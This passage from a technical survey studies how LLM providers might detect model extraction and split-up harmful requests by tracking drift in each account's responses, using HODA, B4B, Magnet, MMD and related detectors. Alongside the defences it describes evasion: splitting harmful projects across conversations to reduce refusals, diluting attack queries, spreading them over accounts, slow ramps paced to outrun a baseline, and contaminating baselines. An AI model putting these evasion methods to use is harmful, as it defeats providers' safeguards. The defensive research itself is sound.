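HODA measures deviation, since it compares each account with normal users. A provider could measure drift by comparing an account's histogram with its own earlier one. The method would be harder to apply to an LLM, whose long answers can differ in wording even when they agree. The provider would need another way to decide whether the copies had settled on an answer, and would have to run several old copies for every request. The probabilities that the model assigns to its own words would take less computation as a measure of uncertainty, but using them to detect misuse by an LLM account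 is still a proposal.

### How much of the model an account has seen

Extraction is cumulative, so a provider might want to track how much each account's queries have revealed about the model. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) does this for image classifiers. The provider trains a group of extra models, 250 in some tests, and has them vote on each input. The response reveals little about the training data when the models agree, and more when they disagree. The provider adds the amount revealed to a running total for the account, which it stores as one number.

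The defense then compares the user's total with what a normal user would have reached after the same number of requests. The larger the gap, the harder the puzzle the user's computer must solve before the response can be read. Attackers' totals grew up to seven times as fast as normal users'.

In a test on handwritten digits, a normal user's total after 10,000 requests was 2,576, while an attacker who sent unrelated photographs reached 5,301. The puzzles increased the normal user's time from 74 seconds to 84, and the attacker's from 74 seconds to nearly six hours. But another attacker sent 8,000 ordinary pictures of digits and reached only 2,047, almost exactly the same amount per request as the normal user. The puzzles hardly slowed this attack, and the copied model was 99.5% accurate.

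That failure matters for LLMs because people can extract a model's abilities with ordinary requests. If Anthropic's account of Moonshot's relay is right, the requests came from real customers, so a measure based on unusual inputs would probably have missed them.

*On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (2022) also objects that the puzzle method needs a model of normal use, but any request to an encoder might be legitimate. An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers that others can use in their own software. Any request to a general-purpose LLM might be legitimate too. The paper mentions entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is, as another way to estimate how much a response reveals. It also warns that puzzle difficulty is hard to set precisely.

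Another approach is to measure how much of a model's output range an account has used. *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues, 2023) tested this on image encoders. B4B divides the output range into 4,096 buckets, so that similar outputs usually fall into the same one, and counts the buckets that each account's outputs have fallen into. An account's outputs covered fewer than 30% of the buckets after 50,000 requests for an ordinary task, such as recognising items of clothing, compared with about 80% after about 100,000 requests with a broad collection of pictures.

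B4B then adds random noise to the outputs. The standard deviation of the noise depends on the share of buckets filled, $c$:

$$\sigma(c)=10^{-6}\left(e^{\ln(10^6)\,c/0.8}-1\right)$$

At 30% coverage the noise is about 0.0002, and at 80% it is about 1. In tests, noise of 0.5 was enough to reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. On a standard test with ten types of object, accuracy for legitimate users fell only from 90.4% to 90.2%, while the accuracy of a copy made with 100,000 requests fell from 68.1% to 12.0%.

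One person may use an LLM for code, recipes and tax questions, while most of the campaigns that Anthropic described concentrated on a few valuable abilities. The February 2026 proposal therefore treats a lack of variety as suspicious. B4B treats variety as suspicious because Dubiński and colleagues assumed that a legitimate user has one narrow task and a thief wants the whole model, but neither assumption fits LLMs well. For one account, a sharp change in variety in either direction is probably more informative than a high or low level.

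B4B and the puzzle method also keep totals that can only grow. An honest customer who tries many projects over several years could fill most of the buckets. To measure drift, a provider would need to record, for each window, how many new buckets an account fills or how its responses are spread among the buckets.

### Misuse that needs only a few responses

Some misuse requires so few responses that it barely changes the distribution. If someone at the invented firm obtains five components of a harmful tool in a month of 1,500 responses, those five responses can change any category's share by at most about a third of a percentage point. That is well within the normal monthly variation in the share of code.

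Splitting a project into parts can also reduce refusals. Isak and Dressman tested two harmful projects on nine models. On average, 18.7% of attempts succeeded when the attacker asked for everything in one message, 26% when the attacker spread the parts over one conversation, and 37.4% when each part had its own conversation. Refusals also caused fewer of the failures when the conversations were separate, so a monitor that counted refusals would have had less to detect. Splitting the work made no meaningful difference for two of the models.

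Their detector, Magnet, looks for the components themselves. An LLM checks the assistant's outputs from conversation $j$ against the experts' list and records the result as a row of ones and zeros, $v_j$. Magnet then combines the rows into the user's inventory:

$$V = v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \dots \lor v_n$$

The symbol $\lor$ means "or", so a component stays in the inventory $V$ once any conversation has produced it. If one conversation produces component A and another, months later, produces B and C, the inventory contains all three. Harmless conversations and repeated components don't change the inventory. Magnet flags the user when the inventory contains a chosen fraction of the components for any project on the list.

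Isak and Dressman's test of 336 scenarios also included a detector that selected the 20 messages in the user's history most similar to descriptions of harmful abilities, then judged them together. In the table, recall is the share of attacks detected, precision is the share of flagged scenarios that were attacks, and F1 combines the two.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 | Attacks caught | Harmless scenarios flagged |
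|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single conversations | 44.6% | 96.2% | 61.0% | 75 of 168 | 3 of 168 |
| Compressed history | 72.0% | 94.5% | 81.8% | 121 of 168 | 7 of 168 |
| Magnet | 75.0% | 95.5% | 84.0% | 126 of 168 | 6 of 168 |

The counts and Magnet's precision were calculated from the published percentages, which fit an even split between attacks and harmless scenarios. Magnet caught 51 more attacks than the detector that judged conversations separately, which is good evidence for combining a user's conversations. It caught only five more than the compressed-history method, which is much weaker evidence that an inventory is the best way to combine them.

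However, the inventory may be harder to evade. In another test, the researchers repeated the messages from one attack conversation up to 25 times, which could push other evidence out of the compressed history. Recall fell from 59% to 43% for the detector that uses this history, and from 73% to 66% for Magnet.

The test of Magnet covered only phishing and homemade incendiary weapons. Each attacker used one user ID, so spreading a project's components over several accounts might defeat Magnet. Magnet can also detect a project only if an expert has already listed its components.

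False marks could also build up, because Magnet never removes a component from the inventory. Suppose the LLM wrongly marks each component in one conversation in a thousand. After 1,000 innocent conversations, each component has a 63% chance of being in the inventory. If a project has five components and three are enough for a flag, the account has about a 74% chance of being falsely flagged, assuming the errors are independent. A company account could also be falsely flagged if several employees each obtain one component for unrelated, legitimate reasons.

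A provider could reduce these false alarms by recording when the account obtained each component and letting old entries expire. But an attacker who knew or guessed the expiry period could evade the detector by working slowly enough.

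## Measuring the difference between two sets of responses

To compare an account's responses from two periods, a provider needs to measure how much they differ and know how large that difference would be if the account's habits had stayed the same. The simplest measures compare the share of responses in each category. Newer detectors compare the texts themselves, but the ones that researchers have tried on language models use requests rather than responses.

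### Comparing categories

Suppose the invented software firm's responses were 60% code, 38% prose and 2% refusals in March, and 50% code, 42% prose and 8% refusals in June. In the table, $a_y$ is the old share of category $y$ and $b_y$ is the new share.

| Measure | Formula | March to June |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | $\tfrac12\sum_y \lvert b_y-a_y\rvert$ | 0.10 |
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence | $\sum_y b_y\ln(b_y/a_y)$ | 0.062 |
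| Population stability index (PSI) | $\sum_y (b_y-a_y)\ln(b_y/a_y)$ | 0.105 |

A total variation distance of 0.10 means that a tenth of the responses would have to change category to turn March's mix into June's. KL divergence measures how badly March's mix predicts June's responses. Code contributes −0.091 to it, prose 0.042 and refusals 0.111, for a total of 0.062 nats. The population stability index (PSI), which banks use to check whether their loan applicants have changed, adds the KL divergences in the two directions.

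The last two measures give more weight to a category whose share has grown several-fold. Refusals rose by only six percentage points, a smaller change than the drop in code, but they account for 79% of the PSI because their share quadrupled. This weighting suits a misuse monitor, which is mostly meant to detect growth in rare kinds of response.

The KL divergence also becomes infinite when responses appear in a category that was empty before. This happens if a thief's attack code makes up 4.8% of a firm's responses and the firm had never received any. A provider can avoid this by assuming that the old share was tiny rather than zero, but the result then depends on the assumed share. The new category adds 0.20 to the divergence if that share is one in 1,500, and 0.51 if it is one in a million. The total variation distance is 0.048 in both cases.

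### How much difference chance produces

Two samples from an unchanged account will still differ a little. For an account whose true mix is known and whose responses are independent, the KL divergence between a window and that mix averages about

$$\frac{k-1}{2n}$$

where $k$ is the number of categories and $n$ the number of responses in the window. With three categories, the probability that chance alone produces a divergence of at least $D$ is roughly $e^{-nD}$. The table applies both formulas to the firm's change of 0.062.

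| Responses in the window | Average divergence from chance | Probability of 0.062 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | 29% |
| 50 | 0.02 | 5% |
| 1,500 | 0.0007 | practically zero |

A shift in the mix that is overwhelming evidence of change in a busy account is therefore almost worthless as evidence in a quiet one. These figures are optimistic because refusals cluster, which adds noise, and because the provider also has to estimate the old mix from a sample. A sample of $m$ responses adds about $(k-1)/(2m)$ to the average.

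For the PSI, the average from chance is about twice as high. A PSI above 0.1 is commonly taken as a sign of moderate change. With three categories and 20 responses, an unchanged account would have a PSI of 0.1 on average, so a provider that applied this rule without considering sample size would often flag accounts with few responses.

Finer categories also raise the noise in KL divergence. With 300 categories and 1,500 responses, chance alone produces an average KL divergence of about 0.10, which is more than the change from March to June.

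### Comparing the texts themselves

If a firm switched from writing accounting software to writing tools for breaking into websites, code might still make up 60% of the responses it receives. To detect the change without listing every category in advance, a provider can run each response through an encoder and compare the resulting lists of numbers, called embeddings. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together.

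The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) then measures how far apart two sets of embeddings are. For a baseline $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and a window $y_1,\dots,y_n$, the usual estimate of its square is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2=\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(y_i,y_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)$$

The measure adds the average similarity between two baseline texts to the average similarity between two texts in the window, then subtracts twice the average similarity between a baseline text and a window text. The result is positive when texts, on average, resemble their own set more than the other set.

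The kernel $k$ defines similarity. A common choice is

$$k(x,y)=e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$$

which is 1 for identical texts and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls. If $\sigma$ is too small, every text seems unlike every other, and if it is too large, they all seem alike.

For example, suppose an encoder gives each response a single number, and $\sigma=1$. The baseline has responses at 0 and 1, and the window has responses at 3 and 4.

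- The two baseline responses are 1 apart, so their similarity is $e^{-1/2}=0.607$.
- The two window responses are also 1 apart, so theirs is 0.607 too.
- The four pairs that cross between the sets are 3, 4, 2 and 3 apart. Their similarities average 0.039, and doubling that gives 0.079.

The squared MMD is 0.607 + 0.607 − 0.079, or about 1.13. If the window's responses had also been at 0 and 1, the result would have been −0.39. Estimates from many samples of the same distribution average zero, so some are negative, even though a true squared distance can't be.

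MMD can also detect changes that don't affect the average. Two responses at 2 have the same average as one at 0 and one at 4, but the squared MMD between these sets is 0.73. In effect, the kernel compares the averages of many features of the embeddings at once, including features that reflect how spread out the embeddings are.

### Detectors that follow each account

Researchers first developed monitors of this kind to protect image classifiers. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) proposed one that compares each client's queries with that client's earlier ones. When a picture arrives, PRADA finds the most similar earlier picture that the classifier put in the same class and records the distance between them. PRADA therefore makes some use of the model's responses, because they determine which pictures it compares.

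Once it has more than 100 distances, PRADA drops the outliers and applies the Shapiro–Wilk test, which gives a score near 1 if the distances follow a bell curve. Juuti and colleagues expected the distances from innocent clients to roughly fit one. Many attackers at the time made artificial pictures by altering earlier ones by a fixed amount, which puts spikes in the distribution and lowers the score.

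PRADA detected all three attacks in a test on a handwritten-digit classifier, with no false positives. It detected two within 140 queries. The third took 5,560 queries, but that attacker had sent about 5,000 random pictures before changing method. PRADA had in effect detected a change in one client's behaviour, although it never compares one period with another.

Detection was harder with traffic signs. The threshold that caught every attack also raised many false alarms for one innocent client, a simulated car that sent a series of photographs of each sign as it approached. Similarly, an LLM user who asks for twenty revisions of one letter will receive twenty very similar responses.

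VarDetect, from *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), was the first of these detectors to use MMD. It was also built for image classifiers. VarDetect keeps each user's last 100 queries in a queue and converts them to embeddings with a neural network trained to separate the classifier's training pictures from noisy versions of them. It then computes the MMD between the queue and the training pictures, and raises an alarm if the MMD passes a threshold.

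VarDetect separated three kinds of attacker from ordinary users, but an attacker could evade it by hiding malicious queries among ordinary ones. On pictures of clothing, it caught attackers when malicious queries made up 15% of an account's queries but missed them at 5%. Pal and colleagues point out that this test also covers shared accounts where only some users are malicious. At the threshold they used in the test, VarDetect also flagged innocent users whose pictures showed kinds of clothing that the classifier had not been trained on.

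D-ADD, the most recent of the three, needs much less data. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *D-ADD*, give each account a window of only 16 or 32 queries in their main tests. They group these by the class that the model assigned, and compare each group with the training pictures of that class:

$$d_c=\lVert\mu_c-\mu'_c\rVert^2+\mathrm{tr}\!\left[\Sigma_c+\Sigma'_c-2(\Sigma_c\Sigma'_c)^{1/2}\right]$$

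Here $\mu_c$ and $\mu'_c$ are the average embeddings of the training pictures and the account's pictures in class $c$. The matrices $\Sigma_c$ and $\Sigma'_c$ describe how the embeddings spread around those averages. The account's score is the average of $d_c$ over its classes, weighted by the number of its queries in each class.

Mei and colleagues chose thresholds that accepted 95% of innocent queries. At those thresholds, D-ADD missed 0% to 4.8% of the malicious queries, depending on the classifier, and up to 5.8% when the innocent users' pictures came from a different source. PRADA missed about 95% of the malicious queries on three of the five classifiers, because these attackers sent ordinary photographs of the wrong things instead of altered pictures. Five percent of innocent queries would still be far too many for a large service to flag.

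Grouping by class was important. When Mei and colleagues compared all of an account's queries with all of the training data at once, the detector performed badly for innocent users who sent only a few kinds of picture. An LLM provider could similarly compare an account's code with other code and its prose with other prose. But these comparisons alone would not detect a change from 60% code to 20%, so the provider would have to track the share of each type separately.

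PRADA, VarDetect and D-ADD do not compare an account's recent mix of responses with its earlier mix. VarDetect and D-ADD measure deviation from the training data. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) notes that attackers can evade PRADA and D-ADD by spreading queries over many accounts.

VarDetect and D-ADD, like HODA, rely on attackers having few inputs that resemble the training data. This condition is less likely to hold for LLMs, because ordinary questions are easy to find.

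### The main test on language models

Liu and colleagues applied MMD to text requests. Their detector works as follows:

1. The provider collects benign requests and computes their embeddings. Liu and colleagues used 80% of the benign requests for this pool and kept the rest for testing.
2. It draws 1,000 pairs of batches from the pool and computes the squared MMD for each pair. The threshold is the 95th percentile of these scores.
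3. When a new window of requests arrives, it compares the window with 20 benign batches of the same size and averages the scores.
4. It flags the window if the average exceeds the threshold.

The kernel averages four widths, which are based on the typical distance between benign requests. The detector needs no examples of attacks, but it needs a pool that attackers have not contaminated.

The test used fourteen pairs of attack and normal requests. In one pair, the attacker sends generated medical questions and the normal users send medical questions from WildChat. In others, the attacker sends text based on Wikipedia to a model that normally classifies film reviews. The main tests used windows of 1,500 requests.

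Liu and colleagues adapted six other detectors to use the same benign data and, where possible, the same embeddings. The table shows the percentage of windows each detector flagged, averaged over the fourteen pairs.

| Detector | What it measures | Benign windows | 5% attack | 10% attack | 25% attack | All attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | Distance between the two sets | 0.3 | 59.0 | 93.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
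| Mahalanobis | Distance of each request from the benign average | 14.2 | 70.5 | 83.2 | 91.9 | 100.0 |
| SEAT | Share of very similar pairs in the window | 13.6 | 31.7 | 64.5 | 93.2 | 100.0 |
| DATE | How unusual each text looks to a trained network | 12.5 | 39.7 | 56.7 | 86.1 | 99.3 |
| Pseudo-energy | Distance from clusters of benign requests | 14.3 | 54.0 | 66.7 | 74.5 | 78.6 |
| CAP | How much of the embedding space the requests cover | 16.8 | 26.4 | 34.8 | 61.9 | 95.4 |
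| PRADA | Distances between neighbouring requests | 7.3 | 18.9 | 25.4 | 58.2 | 77.8 |

MMD was the best overall. The Mahalanobis detector caught more windows with a 5% attack share, but it flagged one in seven benign windows. Liu and colleagues also tried a looser threshold for MMD on five of the pairs, which raised detection at a 5% share from 74.4% to 83.6% and the false positive rate from 0% to 1.6%.

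These are adapted versions. When Liu and colleagues ran a near-original version of PRADA on text, it flagged 51.6% of benign streams and 49.0% of attackers' streams, which is no better than chance. SEAT, which also came from work on images, flagged 14.3% of benign streams and 15.0% of attackers' streams.

Part of the problem was that an attack can make requests either more or less alike than normal. When SEAT flagged unusual scores in both directions, its average detection rate over the five attack shares rose from 33.9% to 78.2%, but its false positives nearly doubled. A monitor of responses would probably need to check both directions too.

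### How far to trust the 0.3%

A threshold at the 95th percentile should flag about 5% of benign windows. MMD flagged far fewer, probably because the threshold comes from comparing single pairs of batches, while each new window's score is an average over 20 comparisons, which varies less. When Liu and colleagues used one comparison instead of 20, the false-positive rate was 5.3%. Using five brought it back to 0.3%.

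A more serious reservation is that the benign windows were drawn at random from the same collection as the baseline. The requests of an innocent teacher or tax adviser will not look like a random sample of everyone's. The 0.3% rate may be a fair guide for traffic pooled from many users of one service, but the rate could be much higher for single accounts, as it was for HODA when innocent users' pictures came from a different collection.

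Comparing each account with its own past would remove lasting differences between people. It would not remove ordinary month-to-month changes in each person's behavior, which are absent from this test.

Detection also varied widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. At a 5% share, MMD caught every window of one attack that wrapped its questions in a fixed template, but only 4% of windows when the attacker sent Wikipedia text to a model that answers questions about Wikipedia passages. At a 10% share, it caught at least 99% of windows for twelve of the pairs, but 61% and 51% for the other two. Attackers are much harder to find when their requests resemble normal use, even if they aren't deliberately disguising them.

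Liu and colleagues tested one case of deliberate disguise, in which the attacker chose requests that resembled benign traffic. This lowered detection somewhat at a 5% share and had no effect at 10% or more. It also made the copied model about nine percentage points less accurate. An attacker with more requests to choose from might lose less accuracy.

### How many responses a window needs

The 5% case is hard for a mathematical reason. If attackers supply a share $\rho$ of a window and the rest is ordinary, then

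$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(\text{window, benign})=\rho^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(\text{attack, benign})$$

When attack responses make up 5% of a window, the squared distance is one four-hundredth of what it would be if they made up the whole window. The chance variation in the estimate is roughly inversely proportional to the window's size, so if the attacker's share halves, the provider needs a window about four times as large. The same is approximately true for the KL divergence and the PSI.

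With a 5% attack share, the detection rate on five of the pairs fell from 74.4% to 1.2% when the window shrank from 1,500 requests to 100. With a 10% share, it fell from 93.6% to 4.8%. By the rule above, reaching 74.4% with a 1% share would take a window of about 37,500 requests.

A person who sends ten requests a day needs 150 days to fill a window of 1,500. If 5% of those requests served an extraction attack, the attacker would have collected 75 responses, too few to be of much use on their own. But the same attacker could run hundreds of such accounts, and a monitor that examined each account separately would take five months to detect any of them.

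Small windows work much better when misuse takes over an account. MMD caught nearly all windows that were at least half attack, whatever the window size. Suppose the person who sends ten requests a day loses their key, and the thief sends ten a day in their place. The thief's requests make up half of a rolling window of 100 after five days. They make up 10% of a rolling window of 1,500 after 15 days, and MMD's detection rate at that size and share was about 94%. If the thief's requests stay at 5% of the traffic, MMD will probably never detect the theft with the small window.

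A provider could run both windows, although each extra test raises the chance of a false alarm. It could also use long windows for busy accounts and accept that it will detect only abrupt changes in quiet ones.

D-ADD uses small windows because an attacker who mixes one harmless query with several malicious ones can keep a large window looking acceptable, but a small window will sometimes contain only malicious queries. This works if a few queries are enough to recognise an attack. A picture of a shoe sent to a classifier of handwritten digits is obviously out of place, but a few queries may not be enough for an LLM, since a coding question could come from almost anyone.

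### A second test, with less encouraging results

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) presents a benchmark that includes MMD, PRADA and SEAT. The paper shares two authors with the earlier study. The benchmark used windows of only 50 requests, and every attack window consisted entirely of attack requests.

| Detector | Ordinary prompts from a fixed pool | Generated questions and follow-ups | Benign windows flagged |
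|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 4 |
| PRADA | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 4 |
| SEAT | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 4 |

The first attack took its prompts from a pool of mostly real chatbot conversations, plus questions from public tests. The second started with a few seed questions and generated the rest from templates and the model's answers. MMD detected all of the second attack and none of the first.

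The small windows may explain part of MMD's poor performance on these prompts, but not all of it, because MMD did well on the generated questions with windows of the same size. If an attacker's prompts come from the same distribution as ordinary traffic, no window is large enough to tell them apart. The benchmark did not include larger windows, so we don't know how close the distribution of these prompts was to that of ordinary traffic.

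Using ordinary prompts also didn't clearly give attackers worse copies. With one pair of models, copies trained on answers to the pool's ordinary prompts averaged 61.1% over six tests, and those trained on the generated questions averaged 59.1%. With another pair, the ordinary prompts did worse, at 57.6% against 63.3%.

The false-positive rates mean very little because they are based on only four benign windows. A detector that flagged half of all benign windows would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none of the four.

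### What a test on responses would need

Both tests on language models used requests alone, so neither measured how well MMD works on responses. It could work better or worse on them. The data-processing inequality applies to complete records and does not carry over to MMD with an encoder and a kernel. For example, two requests with very similar wording might lead to a refusal and a working program, whose embeddings could be much further apart than those of the requests.

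Measuring this difference may be difficult for two reasons. One model writes all the responses, so its style may make different users' responses look more alike than their requests. Responses are also often long, and the encoder in Liu and colleagues' main test processes only the first 512 tokens, so it would miss the rest of a long worked answer. However, if attackers want answers in a fixed layout, their responses may be easier to recognise than their requests, particularly if the questions come from real users.

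As a first step, researchers could send the fourteen sets of attack requests and their normal counterparts to one fixed model, run the same detector on the requests and the responses, and compare the detection rates. This would take little effort, but it would still only measure deviation from a benign pool.

Testing drift detection would require accounts with months of real history, with each account's earlier responses as its baseline. Researchers could insert responses to extraction requests from a known date, varying their share of the account's responses, and record how many days and responses passed before the detector flagged the change. Running the detector on the same accounts without the insertions would give the false-positive rate. WildChat could supply some of this data because it contains both sides of its conversations, but probably few of its users have the 3,000 responses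 needed to fill a baseline and a window of 1,500 each.

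## Choosing the baseline and keeping it clean

A provider can compare an account with its own past, with accounts that use the model in similar ways, or with the whole population. This choice determines which kinds of misuse the provider can detect and how soon it can start looking. The provider also has to update the baseline as people's habits change, and an attacker can exploit those updates to make misuse look normal.

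### Three baselines

| Baseline | What it detects | What it misses | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The account's own past | A change of user or purpose, such as a stolen key | Misuse that began when the account opened | Hundreds or thousands of earlier responses to that account |
| Similar accounts | An account that differs from others doing the same work | Misuse that is common in the group | A reliable way to group accounts |
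| The whole population | Unusual use, even by a new account | A change that leaves the account close to average | Only the current window from the account itself |

Suppose a software firm's refusal rate rises from 2% to 6%, while similar firms average 3% and the whole service averages 4%. The firm is now four points above its own past rate, three above similar firms and two above the service average. A security consultancy whose refusal rate holds steady at 15% is 11 points above the service average, but other security consultancies probably have high refusal rates too, so comparing it with them would remove most of that gap.

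An account's own past is the only baseline that removes all lasting differences between users, but it is also the noisiest. If an account's true refusal rate is 2%, the rate measured from 100 responses will typically be off by 1.4 percentage points, and the rate from 1,500 responses by about 0.4. A light user may take months to receive 1,500 responses, whereas the error in a population average is negligible from the first day.

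Comparing an account with a group of similar accounts is a compromise, but it can fail if the provider groups accounts by the responses they receive. Thousands of accounts from one extraction campaign could then end up together, and each would look normal for its group. Grouping by type of business or by the software that sends the requests would reduce this risk, although an attacker can lie about the business and imitate the software. Nobody seems to have published a test of this approach on LLM accounts.

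### Starting a new account from a group average

A new account has no past. The provider can start with the average of similar accounts and move towards the account's own history as responses accumulate, which statisticians call partial pooling:

$$b=\frac{n}{n+m}\,s+\frac{m}{n+m}\,g$$

Here $b$ is the baseline share for one kind of response, $s$ is its share among the account's first $n$ responses, and $g$ is its average share across the group. The constant $m$ is the number of responses at which the account's history and the group average get equal weight.

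Suppose the group averages 4% refusals, $m$ is 200, and a new account has had five refusals in 50 responses. The account's own rate is 10%, but its history gets a weight of 50/250, or 20%. The baseline is therefore 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 4% = 5.2%. If the account's refusal rate stays at 10%, the baseline reaches 7% after 200 responses and 9.4% after 1,800.

The best value of $m$ depends on how much the accounts in the group differ. If their long-run shares have a standard deviation of $\tau$ around the average, a common choice is

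$$m=\frac{g(1-g)}{\tau^2}-1$$

With an average of 4% and a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points, $m$ is about 195. If the standard deviation were 2.8 points, $m$ would be about 48, and each account's own history would outweigh the average much sooner.

This method has a serious weakness: the baseline gradually shifts toward whatever a new account does. Suppose similar accounts average 60% code and an account opened for extraction gets 98%. The account starts 38 points above its baseline, but with $m$ at 200, the gap shrinks to 19 points after 200 responses and to 3.8 after 1,800. The average account in Alibaba's alleged campaign received about 860 responses a day at the peak, a rate that would have halved the gap in under six hours.

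A provider should therefore keep comparing each account with its group even after the account has its own history. It could also limit how much weight the history gains per day, so that heavy use doesn't make an account look established.

### Frozen and rolling baselines

A frozen baseline stays fixed, for example at an account's first three months. A rolling baseline moves forward with time. The average of the previous 27 days, for example, lags 14 days behind the present.

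A rolling baseline can hide a slow ramp, in which misuse grows so gradually that the baseline shifts along with it. Suppose long worked solutions start at 5% of an account's responses and rise by 0.5 percentage points a day.

| Day | Share of responses | Average of previous 27 days | Gap from rolling baseline | Gap from frozen baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 5.8% | 4.2 points | 5 points |
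| 20 | 15% | 8.5% | 6.5 points | 10 points |
| 30 | 20% | 13% | 7 points | 15 points |
| 60 | 35% | 28% | 7 points | 30 points |

The gap from the rolling baseline never exceeds 7 points, which is the daily rise multiplied by the 14-day lag. An alarm set at 8 points would therefore never sound with the rolling baseline, but would sound on day 16 with the frozen one.

A longer lag forces the attacker to go more slowly. An attacker who knows that the alarm is set at 8 points can add 30 points in about 53 days if the baseline lags 14 days, but needs about 11 months if it lags 90 days. Going slowly also gives the attacker fewer worked solutions. If the account in the table receives 100 responses a day, the ramp yields about 915 extra worked solutions in 60 days, compared with 1,800 if the attacker starts at the full 30 points.

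### Why a frozen baseline goes stale

A frozen baseline reveals any lasting change, including both slow ramps and innocent shifts. A firm that wrote accounting software in January and moved to computer games in June will stay far from its January baseline for as long as it makes games. Updates to the model also make the old baseline outdated.

Khilar measured how quickly thresholds become outdated, using requests from groups of WildChat accounts. Thresholds set to flag 1% of clean weeks flagged 12% of later ones. Some users in the later weeks were more extreme than anyone in the weeks used to set the thresholds, and the overall mix of requests had also changed.

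Updating the thresholds helped, but not always enough. In another of Khilar's tests, the target was a false-positive rate of 5%. For windows of 100 accounts, the actual rate was 18.8% with fixed thresholds and 5.0% with rolling ones. For windows of 500 accounts, the rates were 56.2% and 24.7%, respectively.

Khilar also ran the MMD test from Liu and colleagues with thresholds based on the previous eight weeks. It flagged 11.6% of clean weeks, against a target of 1%. The rate in Liu and colleagues' own evaluation was 0.3%, but that evaluation included no change over time that could cause false alarms.

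All these figures describe requests pooled from many accounts. One account's responses could easily change more from month to month, because a new project can greatly change one person's mix of responses while barely affecting the population average.

### What contamination does to a detector

Baselines can also contain misuse the provider has not noticed. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding attack requests to the benign pool and recalculating the threshold. The table shows the percentage of windows MMD flagged, averaged over their fourteen pairs of attack and normal requests.

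| Attack requests in the baseline | Clean windows | Windows with 5% attack | Windows with 10% attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1 | 59.7 | 90.0 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 31.0 | 88.6 |
| 5% | 62.7 | 0.3 | 57.4 |
| 10% | 93.9 | 62.6 | 0.0 |

Baseline contamination of 1% halved the detection rate for windows with a 5% attack share. At 5% contamination, the detector flagged most clean windows and almost none of the windows with a 5% attack share. Windows made up entirely of attack requests were still easy to detect at every level of contamination.

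These results look erratic, but a simple formula explains them. If attackers supply a share $\rho$ of the window and a share $c$ of the baseline, and the rest of both is ordinary, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(\text{window, baseline})=(\rho-c)^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(\text{attack, benign})$$

The detection rate depends only on the difference between the attack's share of the window and its share of the baseline. In the table's four cases where the shares differ by five points, the detector flagged between 57.4% and 62.7% of windows. When the shares were equal, it flagged almost none.

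The formula also shows why contamination causes false alarms. If 5% of the baseline is attack requests, a clean window is as far from it as a window with 5% attack requests is from a clean baseline. Raising the threshold enough to prevent the false alarm would also mean missing a window with 10% attack requests, which is equally far from the contaminated baseline.

The same arithmetic applies when the baseline is an account's own past responses. If a thief's prompts produced 5% of the baseline responses and the thief continues at that rate, there is no drift to detect. If the thief stops, the owner's normal use may set off an alarm.

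Liu and colleagues' results also give a rough idea of how slow a ramp must be to avoid detection. Suppose an account receives 1,500 responses a day, enough to fill one of their windows, and the baseline lags by 14 days. If MMD works as well on responses as on requests, a ramp of 0.5 points a day may be too fast. The gap from the baseline would settle at 7 points, and MMD flagged about 60% of windows at a gap of 5 points and 89% at a gap of 9. A ramp of 0.1 points a day would probably go undetected, because the gap would be only 1.4 points and MMD flagged just 1.1% of windows at a gap of one point. But that ramp would take 300 days to add 30 points.

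An account's own history is the best baseline for revealing a change of user, but it is also the easiest to contaminate because the user controls everything in it. A baseline drawn from many accounts is much harder to contaminate. In a group of 1,000 equally active accounts, an attacker needs 50 to supply 5% of the responses. If the baseline is a whole service that returns a billion responses a day, supplying even 1% would take ten million a day, more than three times the alleged daily peak of Alibaba's campaign.

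### Evidence from slow ramps

Security researchers studied slow ramps long before LLMs. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) examines a detector for a backbone network, which carries internet traffic between cities. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA) to learn a few patterns that account for most of the normal variation in traffic, then flags traffic that these patterns do not explain.

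In experiments by Rubinstein and colleagues, the attacker wanted to flood one route with traffic. In the week before the flood, the attacker sent varying amounts of junk along that route so that the detector would learn to treat large swings there as normal. Junk that increased traffic on the route's links by an average of 10% raised the share of floods the detector missed from 4% to 24%. In another version, which they called Boiling Frog, the attacker increased the traffic by 5% a week for three weeks, and the flood then had a 50% chance of escaping detection.

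Nelson (2010) compared several growth rates in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*. Increases of 5% or 15% a week made the detector miss many more floods within a few weeks. An increase of 1% a week took much longer to have the same effect but was harder to notice.

Leaving out anything that raised an alert may not be enough to keep a provider's baseline clean. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) considers detectors that follow this rule when they retrain on new sensor readings. The rule blocks sudden changes, but an attacker can still introduce a series of small ones. Each accepted change moves the detector's baseline a little closer to the final attack.

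Slow poisoning does not always work. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) tested a neural network that monitors industrial equipment and retrains on a blend of old and new data. The network resisted poisoning for all ten attacks taken from a water-treatment dataset. However, a treatment plant repeats similar physical cycles, while an LLM user may start a different kind of work next month, so a detector for LLM accounts has to accept much larger changes. This gives an attacker more room to shift the baseline.

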